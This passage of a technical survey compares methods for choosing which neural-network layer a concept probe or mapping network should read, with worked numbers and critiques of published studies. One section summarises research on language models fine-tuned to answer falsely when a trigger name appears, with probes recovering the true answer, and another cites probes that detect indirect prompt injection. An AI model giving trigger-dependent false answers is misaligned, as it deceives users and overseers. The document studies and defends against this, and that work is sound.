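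Starting from the parent's layer adds another risk, because a mistake about a parent can affect its children. If random variation made layer 12 look best for EmptyTrain, the search for EmptyWagon would begin at layer 12 and never try layer 14. The searches for any concepts in EmptyWagon's definition would then start at layer 12 or closer to the input. Placing the parent too close to the output does less damage, because the search only has to train a few more networks for the child, unless a flat stretch or a dip stops it first.

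A child's best layer can also be closer to the output than its parent's, even if the search has worked correctly. The definitions of RuralTrain and MixedTrain both mention empty wagons. If a TypeC network computed RuralTrain early and MixedTrain late, it might keep information about empty wagons until it had computed MixedTrain. The published algorithm gives each concept only one parent. If the parent of the empty-wagon concept were RuralTrain, the search would start too close to the input.

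The source code of RevelioNN, Agafonov and Ponomarev's library, instead searches from the best layer of every parent and keeps the result with the highest score. For TypeC, this means nine searches for six concepts. The extra searches reduce the chance of missing a concept's best layer because of one badly placed parent. But the code doesn't store earlier results, so if both parents have the same best layer, it trains on the same layers again.

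The search order also depends on how the ontology defines its concepts. An ontology could define TypeA directly in terms of wagons, without WarTrain and EmptyTrain, and still classify the same trains as TypeA. The three wagon concepts would then be one step from the target instead of two, so their searches would start at the last layer. The main network would be the same, so distance in the ontology can only be a rough guide to where the network represents a concept.

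Ponomarev and Agafonov write that with a reasonable patience, their search never missed the best layer in their experiments, though they accept that it could. This is weaker support than it sounds, because they drew the two patterns from the same experiments. A stricter test would use new main networks and a different ontology. Their pseudocode also chooses each layer by its score on the test pictures, so the chosen layer's score is likely to be a little too high. In their later paper on the library, they list as a disadvantage that the heuristic search can't always find the most informative layer.

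If an exhaustive search would take too long, a coarse sweep is a safer way to save time than stopping early. The builder trains on every third layer, then on the two layers on each side of the best one. For a network with 48 layers, this takes 16 trainings and then up to four more. The sweep can miss a narrow peak, but it covers the whole depth of the network, and a mistake about one concept doesn't affect the others. The builder can then run a single round of Input Reduce on the chosen layer to see whether a smaller set of its neurons does better.

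## Choosing a layer by a score or a rule

A builder can compute a score for each candidate layer directly from its activations, then train a mapping network only on the layer with the best score. Other methods train a probe on every layer and choose one by a rule other than just taking the highest accuracy.

### Informative and regular activations

In *Concept Probing*, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues propose a method that picks a layer for each concept by how informative and how regular the layer's activations are with respect to that concept. They check it against an exhaustive analysis of several networks and datasets.

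The mutual information between a layer's activations and the label can't rank the layers alone, because it is the same for nearly all of them. Suppose half of the pictures show an empty wagon, so the label carries one bit of information. If no two pictures with different labels produce exactly the same activations in a layer, those activations determine the label, and the mutual information is also one bit. Nearly every layer meets this condition, because two pictures rarely agree on thousands of real numbers. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* gives this as the reason for not using raw mutual information to order layers.

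Activations can be informative even if they relate to the label irregularly. In a layer with a single activation, for example, trains with and without an empty wagon could occupy alternating intervals of its range. The activation would determine the label, but a mapping network with one hidden layer of ten ReLU neurons can separate at most 12 such intervals. Its output before the final sigmoid is a line with up to ten bends, so it has at most eleven straight pieces, each of which crosses the threshold at most once. With 30 intervals, the network would misclassify many trains. A single neuron would be enough if all the trains with an empty wagon had activations above some value and all the others fell below it.

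Researchers often get around the tie by measuring information through a probe. In *On the Performance of Concept Probing*, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues treat a probe's accuracy as an estimate of the mutual information between activations and concept. V-information makes the dependence on the probe explicit. For a concept present in half the examples, it is

V-information = 1 − (the best probe's average cross-entropy on new examples, in bits)

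A probe with an average loss of 0.3 bits recovers 0.7 bits.

V-information and ROC AUC can favor different layers. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, ROC AUC peaked at layer 23 in both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, while V-information peaked at layer 28 in Qwen3-4B and layer 18 in Qwen3-8B. One possible reason is that making a probe's outputs more extreme without changing their order can lower its V-information but doesn't affect its ROC AUC. The disagreement could also be partly noise, because the layers were chosen from a single measurement per model.

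The researchers made the final choice there by ROC AUC, which they computed separately for each level of problem difficulty and then averaged. Other builders could copy this precaution. Models fail more often on hard problems, so a probe could otherwise have scored well just by telling hard problems from easy ones.

### Scores without step-by-step training

A linear probe doesn't have to learn gradually. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) scores layers with ridge regression, which has an exact solution:

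w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Each row of X holds one example's activations, y holds the labels, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. When there are more activations than examples, the same weights can be computed with a smaller calculation, w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y. The first residual stage of ResNet-18 has 200,704 activations, but with 800 pictures this means solving only 800 equations in 800 unknowns.

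The method adds a term for isotropy (how evenly a layer's activations spread in all directions) and starts from the layer with the best combined score. With a small λ, the training fit would look excellent at every wide layer, so a builder who borrows the idea should measure the fit on pictures not used for training.

*Evaluating Image Editing with LLMs* (2026) avoids probes at this stage. Its method, EditProbe, judges edited pictures from the hidden activations of a transformer. To choose the layer, it computes

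S(ℓ) = α·KL(ℓ) + β·LDR(ℓ) + γ·H(ℓ)

where KL is a measure of how far two distributions differ, LDR is a ratio that measures how well the layer discriminates, and H is entropy, a measure of spread. EditProbe puts all three on a common scale, takes the layer with the highest sum, and keeps it for all later training.

The weights α, β and γ can determine which layer is chosen. Suppose one layer scores 1.0, 0.2 and 0.3 on the three measures, and another scores 0.3, 1.0 and 0.5. With equal weights the second layer wins by 1.8 to 1.5, but doubling α puts the first ahead by 2.5 to 2.1. The safest way to set the weights is to compare the resulting choices with actual probe accuracies.

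If entropy is computed from the activations alone, it also ranks the layers in the same order for every concept, even though EmptyWagon and EmptyTrain peaked at different layers of the TypeA ResNet-18.

A builder could justify preferring layers with either high or low entropy. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) derives three families of criteria from several hypotheses about why middle layers can outperform the last one. One hypothesis is that these layers encode rich and diverse information. Another is that they compress redundant information and keep the structure that the task needs. Diversity tends to raise entropy, while compression tends to lower it.

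### Comparing maps of activations

In *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps*, D'Aquin (2023) scores layers by first reducing each one to a small self-organizing map. The map is a grid of units, each with a vector as long as the layer's activation vector. For every training example, the program finds the unit whose vector is most similar to the activations, then moves the vectors of that unit and its neighbors closer to the activations. As a result, similar activations end up at nearby units. D'Aquin trained one 15 × 15 map (225 units) per layer, without concept labels.

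The program next counts how often each unit is the closest match, first for the whole dataset and then only for examples of the concept. The score is the relative entropy between the two sets of frequencies:

D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the concept's examples that land on unit i and qᵢ is the share of all examples that do. If a map had four equally used units and 70% of the concept's examples landed on one of them, with 10% on each of the others, D would be about 0.45 using natural logarithms. If the concept's examples spread out like everything else, D would be zero.

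The ratio pᵢ/qᵢ equals the share of unit i's examples that have the concept, divided by the concept's share of the whole dataset. D is therefore high when the concept's examples land on units that few other examples reach. A detector that used only the map would need this separation.

A detector that reads the activations directly can do much better than one restricted to the map. The map reflects whatever varies most in a layer. In a picture of a train, that might be the background or the train's position, so an empty wagon could have almost no effect on which unit matches best. A probe could still find the wagon by weighting a few activations, even while D stayed near zero.

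D'Aquin compared relative entropy with three other measures: the inverse of the entropy of the concept's frequencies, the cosine distance between the concept's frequencies and the overall ones, and the F-measure (which combines precision and recall) of the unit that best matched the concept. Since nobody knew the correct scores, d'Aquin assumed that a network represents its own output classes better in layers closer to the output. A good measure should then rise with depth, and rise similarly for each class.

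The first network had three layers and predicted from a painter's biography whether a major museum displays their work, with 72.6% accuracy. Relative entropy rose toward the output for both classes, while each of the other measures behaved very differently between the two classes. The second network, a ResNet-18 with an added layer, estimated people's ages from photographs with an average error of 6.44 years. Relative entropy broadly met the requirements again, but the other measures were more consistent than they had been for the first network.

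The assumption is reasonable for output classes but a weak basis for choosing layers for other concepts. A measure that always rose with depth would pass the test, and would then choose the last layer for EmptyWagon. D'Aquin's results don't always rise with depth, since painters from Antwerp and from New York City stood out in the embedding layer, probably because of the vocabulary in their biographies. But the experiments didn't include a comparison with the accuracy of probes on the same layers, so they don't show how often relative entropy finds the best layer.

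Scores for different concepts are also hard to compare, because rarer concepts can score higher. A concept that covers half of the dataset can't score above log 2, or 0.69, because even if all of a unit's examples have the concept, that is only twice its share of the dataset. A concept that covers a fifth can score up to 1.61. D'Aquin found higher average scores for ethnicities than for genders and suggested that ethnicity matters more to the age network. But the photographs include more ethnic groups than genders, so the average ethnic group is smaller, and this alone could raise the scores.

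Chance inflates the scores of rare concepts further. Twenty painters picked at random would land on at most 20 of the 225 units. If the whole dataset were spread evenly across the units, these 20 painters would score at least log(225/20), or 2.42, despite having nothing in common, whereas 2,000 random painters would average about 0.06. D'Aquin included artistic movements with just over 20 painters. Choosing a layer for one concept is safer than comparing concepts, because the number of examples is the same at every layer.

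### The earliest layer that is nearly as good

Some rules start from a complete layer sweep and deliberately pass over the most accurate layer. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, propose the Earliest Informative Layer. It is the first layer ℓ for which

AUC(ℓ) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (AUC of the best layer − 0.5)

Suppose five layers have ROC AUCs of 0.55, 0.80, 0.93, 0.95 and 0.94. The best layer is 0.45 above chance, and 95% of that is 0.4275, so the threshold is 0.9275. The rule picks layer 3, the first layer above the threshold. Its ROC AUC is 0.02 lower than the best layer's, but it is closer to the input. If every probe scores below 0.5, no layer qualifies and the rule picks the middle layer.

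Mallen and colleagues wanted probes that would give the true answer even when a model gave a false one. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. In one set of addition problems, for example, the models accepted a sum in prompts with "Bob" if its first digit was one too high. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 versions.

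They trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. In the middle layers, the probes' outputs usually still matched the correct answer, even though the models gave the wrong one on Bob's prompts. In later layers, the results were less predictable.

The late layers still contained the correct answer, since a probe trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts reached a ROC AUC of 0.862 at the final layer, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. A more likely explanation is that late layers also contain the answer the model is about to give. The two answers match on Alice's prompts, so a probe trained on them can't learn from the labels which one to use. Middle layers may contain less information about the coming output, so a probe there would mainly learn the correct answer.

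Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between a weak and a strong probe each method recovered. The weak probe was trained on Bob's prompts with his wrong labels, and the strong probe on Alice's prompts with correct labels, both at the final layer. The best method used logistic regression on pairs of activations, one recorded with the true answer attached to the question and one with the false answer. At the Earliest Informative Layer, it recovered 89% of the gap. When the probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%. On those hard questions, the weak and strong probes had average ROC AUCs of 0.53 and 0.87, so recovering 75% of the gap corresponds to a ROC AUC of about 0.79.

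These results are good evidence that accuracy on familiar examples isn't enough to choose a layer. They are weaker evidence for the exact rule, because Mallen and colleagues partly motivated it with the same experiments in which they used it. The models were also small and are now old (Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B). A builder working with a newer model should repeat the test with two kinds of text instead of assuming that the middle layers will generalize best.

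The 95% bar can also be too strict when a concept is hard to detect. An earlier layer can score 0.025 below the best layer and still qualify if the best score is 1.0, but only 0.005 below if the best score is 0.60. With 1,000 balanced test examples, a ROC AUC of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.018, so chance could decide which layer comes first. Using the same examples for every layer removes some of this noise, but a fixed allowance of one standard error would be more stable.

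### The steepest rise

One can also look for the layer where a concept emerges. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022) proposed measuring how much information each layer of a language model adds to the previous one. In the example above, the ROC AUC rises most at layer 2, from 0.55 to 0.80. A detector there would be much worse than one at layer 3 or 4, because the score keeps rising after layer 2.

Kunz and Kuhlmann tested their measures on two pairs of grammatical tasks, each with a simpler and a more complex task. The measures confirmed the expected order for only one pair. Their goal was to locate where information appears, not to build the most accurate detector.

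Palit, Draye and colleagues use a related rule in their preprint *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026). They train a linear probe on every layer and average its score w · h over examples with the concept. The belief point is the layer where this average rises most from one layer to the next, though the name doesn't imply that the model holds a belief.

| Model | Toxicity | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
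| Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) | Layer 22 | Layer 14 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers) | Layer 14 | Layer 1 |

The belief point for toxicity is late in both models, but the belief point for truthfulness is in the middle of one model and at the very start of the other. Two small models aren't enough to tell whether this reflects a real difference in how they process statements.

The rule only makes sense if scores from different layers are on the same scale. A dot product grows when the vectors get longer, even if the two groups of examples are no easier to separate. The rule also uses only examples with the concept. Suppose that at layer 10 the average score is 5 for examples with the concept and 1 for examples without it, and at layer 11 the averages are 12 and 9. The average for examples with the concept rises by 7, but the gap between the groups shrinks from 4 to 3.

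Palit and colleagues use the belief point to trace the computations that raise a probe's score, and one of their experiments indirectly tests the layers it selects. They removed the internal features that contributed to the probe's score but not to the model's next token. For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, the average score fell from 102.5 to 41.3 and the next token never changed. For truthfulness at layer 1 of Llama-3.2-1B, the score stayed at 0.11. The steepest rise there may have been too small to indicate anything important.

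They also predicted a probe's accuracy from the structure of the traced computations. Predictions from 35 measurements, such as how much of the influence runs through a few features, had a rank correlation of 0.91 with actual accuracy, compared with 0.08 for a baseline that used only the layer's depth. The measurements could help explain why a layer is good, but they can't replace a layer sweep, because each trace starts from a trained probe.

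### Waiting for the direction to settle

A concept's direction in a language model usually changes from layer to layer. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry tracks these changes and recommends reading the concept after its direction has settled. The direction at each layer is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, scaled to length 1.

Henry's method divides the model's layers into segments around the peaks of the separation curve, as in the Concept Allocation Zone work. Suppose the separation at layers 0 to 7 is 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6. The peaks are at layers 2 and 6, and the lowest point between them is at layer 4. The first segment ends there, so Henry takes the direction at layer 4 and calls the next layer, 5, the handoff layer. The second segment runs to the end of the model, so its handoff layer is the last layer.

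Henry describes the handoff layer as the point where rotation stops, but rotation isn't used to find it. The segment boundary comes entirely from the separation curve. The preprint's earlier version described a rotation threshold, but according to the second version, from August 2026, no result ever used one.

A concept's direction rotates a lot from the start of a segment to the end. The cosine between the two directions averaged 0.285 across every combination of 29 models and 17 concepts. When Henry estimated a direction twice at the same layer, using separate halves of the same examples, the cosine was about 0.97 in most of the models checked. That check used the layers with the clearest separation, so it probably understates the noise at the start of a segment, but noise is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

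After the segment, the direction still changes, but less. In 45.2% of the segments, the handoff layer is the segment's last layer, so its direction necessarily matches the settled direction. In the others, the average cosine between the settled direction and the direction one layer later was 0.828. Henry didn't measure whether the settled direction lasts until the output.

To test the handoff layer, Henry erased the concept's direction from the residual stream, replacing each vector h with

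h − (h · u)u

where u is the direction, and then measured how much separation remained at the model's last layer. Erasing at the handoff layers left less separation than erasing at the peaks in 341 of the 493 combinations, or 69.2%.

The handoff layers are always at least as deep as the peaks, and erasing a direction late gives the model fewer layers in which to rebuild it. Henry therefore ran a control with other layers at similar depths. The handoff layers outperformed them in only 263 of the 493 combinations, or 53.3%, which is indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.456). Henry concludes that the advantage came from depth, not from anything special about the handoff layer. This overturns the claim in Henry's post about the first version that the handoff layer was a solution to the problem of where to extract probes.

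Even without this result, rotation would be a poor reason to avoid a layer when building a detector. Suppose a layer only rotates all the activation vectors by 90 degrees. The concept's directions before and after could have a cosine of zero, but a linear probe trained after the rotation would be as accurate as one trained before it, because its learned weights would be rotated too. Rotation causes trouble if someone trains a probe at one layer and uses it at another, but mapping networks normally read the same layer in training and in use.

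Henry's experiments measure the effect of erasing a direction, not the accuracy of detecting a concept, so they don't show that peak layers are worse inputs for a mapping network. They do show that comparing layers at different depths can be misleading, since without the control, the 69.2% would have looked like strong support for the rule.

### Which methods save training

The table compares the cost of choosing layers for 20 concepts in a main network with 32 layers. A full sweep trains 640 probes.

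| Method | What it needs from each layer | Training needed to choose the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy of maps (d'Aquin) | Counts of the best-matching units | 32 maps, shared by all concepts |
| Ridge fit and isotropy (*Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*) | An exact linear fit for each concept | 640 fits, none step by step |
| Weighted statistics (*Evaluating Image Editing with LLMs*) | Three statistics | None |
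| Earliest Informative Layer (Mallen and colleagues) | A probe's ROC AUC | 640 probes |
| Belief point (Palit and colleagues) | A probe's average score on positive examples | 640 probes |
| Handoff layer (Henry) | The average activations with and without the concept | None |

All of these methods still require running the labelled examples through the main network and recording every candidate layer. For a language model with fast linear probes, recording can take longer than training, so replacing training with a faster score may save little time. If each mapping network takes half an hour to train, however, a full sweep would take 320 hours.

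A score that is quick to compute is more useful for making a shortlist than for picking a single layer. The builder can train mapping networks on the three best-scoring layers for each concept and keep the one with the highest validation accuracy. For 20 concepts, this takes 60 trainings, or 30 hours. Using a shortlist also protects against a score that favors layers suited to a linear probe when the final detector has hidden layers.

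Before relying on the shortlist, the builder should run a full sweep for two or three concepts of different kinds, such as a small visual detail and a property of the whole train. If the best layer overall has a ROC AUC of 0.95 and the best shortlisted layer reaches 0.94, the shortlist is good enough for most purposes. If the best shortlisted layer reaches only 0.80, the time saved isn't worth the loss, and the coarse sweep of every third layer is better.

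## Feeding in several layers at once

A detector can also take input from many layers and learn during its own training which ones help, so nobody has to pick a layer for each concept. A detector that used the raw activations from many layers would need too many weights, so most of these detectors compress each layer's activations before combining them.

### The simultaneous mapping network

Agafonov and Ponomarev's library includes such a detector, the simultaneous mapping network. It takes all the layers the user lists as input and simultaneously predicts every concept relevant to the main network. For the TypeA version of ResNet-18, training it once would replace the 50 training runs of an exhaustive search.

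According to the source code of RevelioNN, the network works as follows:

1. Each convolutional layer gets its own decoder. A 1 × 1 convolution computes weighted sums of the layer's channels (20 in the library's example), and the decoder applies ReLU before averaging each one over the grid.
2. Each dense layer also gets a decoder, which computes 20 weighted sums of the layer's activations.
3. The network joins all the decoder outputs into one vector and passes it through shared layers of 160, 80, 40 and 20 neurons.
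4. Each concept has its own output block, which turns the last 20 numbers into a probability. In the example, this block is a single neuron.

The saving is easy to count for ResNet-18 with pictures of 224 × 224 pixels. Suppose the detector reads one set of activations from the end of each of the four residual stages:

| Stage | Channels | Grid | Activations | Decoder weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
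| First | 64 | 56 × 56 | 200,704 | 1,280 |
| Second | 128 | 28 × 28 | 100,352 | 2,560 |
| Third | 256 | 14 × 14 | 50,176 | 5,120 |
| Fourth | 512 | 7 × 7 | 25,088 | 10,240 |
| Total | 960 | | 376,320 | 19,200 |

A mapping network with ten neurons in its first layer would need about 3.8 million weights to take all 376,320 activations as input, and would detect only one concept. The simultaneous network needs 19,200 weights to reduce the 960 channels to 20 numbers per stage. With its shared layers and five concept blocks, it has about 49,000 parameters, compared with 18.8 million for five separate 10-5-1 networks.

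The saving shrinks as more layers are added. A worked example for RevelioNN feeds all 20 batch-normalisation layers of a ResNet-18 into a detector for eight concepts. These layers have 4,800 channels in total, so the detector has about 178,000 parameters.

The parameter counts make Agafonov and Ponomarev's claim about overfitting plausible, but their description of the library doesn't compare the network's accuracy with that of a single-layer search. Unlike an exhaustive search, the network also doesn't show which layer a concept is easiest to read from.

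### What averaging keeps and loses

Averaging over the grid loses the positions of features, but the ReLU before it lets the decoder keep more than plain channel averages would. Take the earlier pair of trains with nearly the same channel averages, one with a circle in its short wagon and the other with a circle in its long wagon. Suppose one channel is 1 wherever there is a long wagon and another is 1 wherever there is a circle. A decoder can compute

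ReLU(long + circle − 1)

at each position. For the first train the result is zero everywhere, because the two channels are never active in the same place. For the second train it is 1 where they overlap, so the average is above zero.

Averages also retain some information about quantity. If a channel is equally active for every long wagon, two long wagons produce twice the average of one, which helps with a concept such as LongTrain. Small details are harder to detect in an average. A feature that covers nine positions of a 56 × 56 grid contributes only 0.3% of its strength, and weak activity elsewhere in the picture can hide it. The decoder can learn a negative offset so that ReLU removes some of that background, but this works only if the feature is stronger than the background.

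### Training all the concepts together

The shared layers let concepts with few positive examples benefit from what the network learns for the others. But every picture needs a label for every concept, and all the concepts have to be readable from the same few numbers.

Smirnov, Agafonov and Shilov (2024), in *Studying Trustworthiness of Neural-Symbolic Models for Enterprise Model Classification via Post-Hoc Explanation*, used a particularly narrow version of this approach. Their main networks sorted business diagrams into eight classes based on the number of nodes of each type, such as "goal" or "rule". The mapping network took all the dense layers as input, compressed them to eight shared numbers, and used those numbers to predict which of 20 node types a diagram contained.

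Smirnov and colleagues compared three ways of training the main network. Average detection accuracy was similar for all three, but 15 of the 20 node types were easiest to detect in the network that also received inputs computed from expert rules. They conclude that this network deserves more trust. Reading all the layers at once weakens that conclusion, because the first layer computes weighted sums of the node counts, and a detector can often recover a node type there even if the rest of the main network ignores it.

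The simultaneous network can also use the ontology during training. For example, a train is a LongFreightTrain exactly when it is both a LongTrain and a FreightTrain, but separately trained detectors can give outputs that break this rule. RevelioNN's *Advanced Usage* describes an optional semantic loss, which penalises such outputs. For concept probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

semantic loss = −log(probability that the concepts satisfy the rules)

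where the calculation treats the concepts as independent. Suppose the network outputs 0.9 for LongTrain, 0.9 for FreightTrain and 0.1 for LongFreightTrain. Four combinations of yes and no obey the rule, and their probabilities add up to 0.081 + 0.081 + 0.081 + 0.009 = 0.252, so the loss is 1.38. If the output for LongFreightTrain rises to 0.9, the sum becomes 0.748 and the loss falls to 0.29.

The calculation doesn't use labels, so the builder can also apply it to unlabelled pictures. However, it rewards consistency, and consistent outputs can still be wrong. For example, a network that outputs zero for all three concepts has no semantic loss, whatever the train looks like. The ordinary loss on labelled pictures has to prevent this.

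There is little evidence that semantic loss helps. The developers report good results with partly labelled data but give no figures in the library's documentation. Smirnov and colleagues tried the loss on their main networks, where average accuracy was 0.920 with it and 0.929 without it. This result is weak evidence about mapping networks because it comes from a different use of the loss and only 112 diagrams.

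Switching on the loss can also mislead anyone studying the main network. The mapping network may learn to work out LongFreightTrain from the other two concepts, in which case its accuracy doesn't show that the main network represents LongFreightTrain anywhere.

### Weighted sums of layers

Since a transformer's residual stream has the same number of entries at every layer, a detector can simply add the layers together. The usual method, known as weight mixing or scalar mixing, computes

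h = s₁h(1) + s₂h(2) + … + s_L h(L)

where h(ℓ) is the vector from layer ℓ and the weights s are positive and add up to 1. Training sets the weights along with the probe that reads h. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries, a linear probe on the sum has 4,096 weights plus the 32 mixing weights. Joining the layers end to end, which researchers call concatenation, would require 131,072.

The sum is less flexible because the probe has to use the same direction for every layer. By the rules of arithmetic,

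w · h = s₁(w · h(1)) + s₂(w · h(2)) + … + s_L(w · h(L))

so only the size of each layer's contribution can vary. This is a drawback if a concept's direction rotates with depth, as Henry found. Concatenation allows a separate direction for each layer.

Many researchers have also used the mixing weights to locate information, assuming that a layer with a large weight matters most. Fayyaz and colleagues (2021) argue in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* that this can mislead because layers differ in norm, the length of their vectors. Suppose two layers carry the same signal, but the second layer's vectors are ten times as long. For both to contribute equally to the sum, the weights must be about 0.91 and 0.09. Someone judging by the weights alone would conclude that the first layer was ten times as important.

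Scaling every layer's vectors to the same length removes this problem, but the weights can still be hard to interpret because neighbouring layers of a residual stream are often very similar. If two layers were identical, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would give the same sum as 0.1 and 0.9, so the split between them would be arbitrary.

Fayyaz and colleagues instead compare layers by minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. One way to calculate it is to send the labels in blocks. The first block takes one bit per yes-or-no label. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next, which takes −log₂ p bits per label, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct answer. They retrain the probe after each block.

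For example, suppose 1,000 labels are split into blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600. At layer A, the code length per label in these blocks is 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 bits, which adds up to 360 bits. At layer B, it is 1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 bits, or 450 in total. Both probes end up equally good, but layer A's probe got there with fewer examples. A builder with few labels should therefore prefer layer A, but couldn't tell this from final accuracy alone.

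By this measure, Fayyaz and colleagues found linguistic knowledge mostly in the deeper layers of ELECTRA and the earlier layers of XLNet, two language models of a similar type. The method requires several training runs per layer, so it brings back the layer sweep that mixing was meant to avoid. It can show where a concept is readable, but a weighted sum can still be a good input for a detector even if its weights are hard to interpret.

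### Detectors that combine the layers of language models

In the University of Potsdam master's thesis *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, Preiß (2025) built a detector for a language model's factual mistakes. The model, usually Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, read a question and a proposed answer, then judged whether the answer was correct. The detector had to predict from the last token's vectors whether that judgement was wrong.

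It uses the same small network to reduce each layer's vector from 4,096 numbers to 1,024. One version sends all the reduced vectors to a final linear layer. The other computes the cosine between each pair of layers and sends only these cosines, so it detects mistakes from how similar the layers are to one another.

Preiß compared both with simpler detectors on three sets of questions, HaluEval, TruthfulQA and ReFact. The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are right with the share of mistakes the detector catches.

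| Detector | HaluEval, when choosing the design | Average on the dataset used for training | Average on the other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, cosines | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| All layers, no cosines | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Last layer | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Middle layer | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| A separate classifier per layer, combined | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| All layers joined without compression | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.41 |

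The poor result for uncompressed layers fits the earlier argument about surplus inputs. The version Preiß selected has about 537 million weights in its first layer, while HaluEval supplied about 7,000 training examples. The shared network still has a lot of weights, about 10.5 million, but it applies the same weights to every layer.

The gain over a single layer is small and uncertain. Preiß tried 130 designs and compared them on the test examples, so the best score was probably somewhat lucky. When the cosine version was trained again, its F1 score on HaluEval was 0.79, which is 0.01 higher than with the last or middle layer alone. Preiß also didn't test the layers in between, and one of them might have done better than either.

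Training was also sometimes unstable, which the averages don't show. On ReFact, nine of the ten training runs for each all-layer version had an F1 score of zero on the validation examples, and Preiß left those runs out of the averages. The cosine version also did worse on other language models. Across eight models tested on TruthfulQA, it averaged 0.51, compared with 0.63 for the version without cosines.

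Combining layers didn't help the detectors transfer to new questions. All six scored at least 0.17 lower on datasets they hadn't trained on. When Preiß used the all-layer detectors to correct the model's judgements, accuracy rose by nearly 20 percentage points on HaluEval with a detector trained on that dataset, but fell on every dataset the detector hadn't seen.

Preiß also plotted the final layer's weights after one training run. They were largest for the middle layers in the cosine version and grew toward the output in the other version. Preiß rightly cautions that this doesn't prove those layers are useful. The norm objection applies to the version without cosines, because its numbers can be larger for some layers than for others. Cosines don't depend on vector length, which may partly explain why the two plots differ.

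Meyoyan and Del Corro leave the choice of tokens, as well as layers, to training. Their classifier first summarises the tokens within each layer, then combines the layer summaries into one vector. They cite earlier findings that combinations beat single layers, including work on predicting upcoming tokens in which several layers together did much better than the top layer. But the top layer is often a weak choice, as the layer profiles showed, so beating it doesn't show that a combination is better than the best single layer. The same caution applies to the earlier tool-use result, where probes on all the layers beat probes on the middle and last layers.

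*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) starts from the best single layer, which makes the comparison fairer. It ranks the layers by how well probes perform on them, then adds the next layer on the list only if performance improves. The resulting detector reads a small number of layers in full. The weakness is the ranking, because the second-best layer is often a neighbour of the best one and repeats much of its information, while a layer useful only in combination may rank too low for the procedure to try it. Each extra layer is also another chance for a lucky improvement, so a builder should require a gain larger than the sampling error.

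Adding neighbouring layers can even lower accuracy. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) tests probes for hidden instructions that reach a language model through outside material, such as a web page. Linear probes on one layer had an average ROC AUC of 0.964 across four depths. Joining three adjacent layers reduced the average to 0.956 and the worst result from 0.948 to 0.921. The best result barely changed, from 0.972 to 0.971.

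Those differences are small, and all the probes had the same learning rate and ten rounds of training, which may not have suited the larger ones. Still, we would expect this result if adjacent layers add many weights but little new information. Anyone combining layers should therefore start with a few that are far apart, put their activations on a common scale, and keep the combination only if it beats the best single layer on new examples.

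## Why the most accurate layer can be the wrong one

The layer that scores highest in a sweep may not be the best one to use. Its lead may be due to chance. The probe may have learned to compute much of the concept itself, or to detect a feature that usually accompanies it. Even when the probe does detect the concept in the activations, the main network may never use that concept.

### The best of many scores

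Suppose we test 18 layers on 1,000 pictures each, and every layer has a true accuracy of 90%. If the errors are independent, the highest score will on average be about 1.7 points above the true accuracy. If the layers share a test set, and the difficulty of its pictures accounts for half of the variance in the scores, the gap falls to about 1.2 points.

Small test sets make the problem worse. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* uses the third of ResNet-18's four stages for most of its later experiments, because its two concepts were easiest to detect there on average. One concept, a transition from fine detail to a smooth area, had only 20 validation images, so misclassifying one changed the accuracy by 5 percentage points. Earlier research supports the choice better than the score does, because it found neurons for this concept at intermediate depth in another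 network.

Measuring the chosen layer again on separate test pictures corrects the reported accuracy, but the choice can still be wrong. If two layers have true accuracies of 92% and 90%, and the builder tests each on a different 200 validation pictures, the worse layer scores higher about one time in four. Repeating the sweep on several random splits of the data shows how often the top-scoring layer changes. If it keeps changing, the leading layers are practically tied and any of them will do for a detector.

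### Probes that learn the concept themselves

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn without help from the main network. Their probes labelled each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech, such as singular noun. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They define

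selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The main network was ELMo, a language model from 2018. The table shows results for two of its layers:

| Probe | Layer | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | First | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear | Second | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | First | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
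| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | First | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

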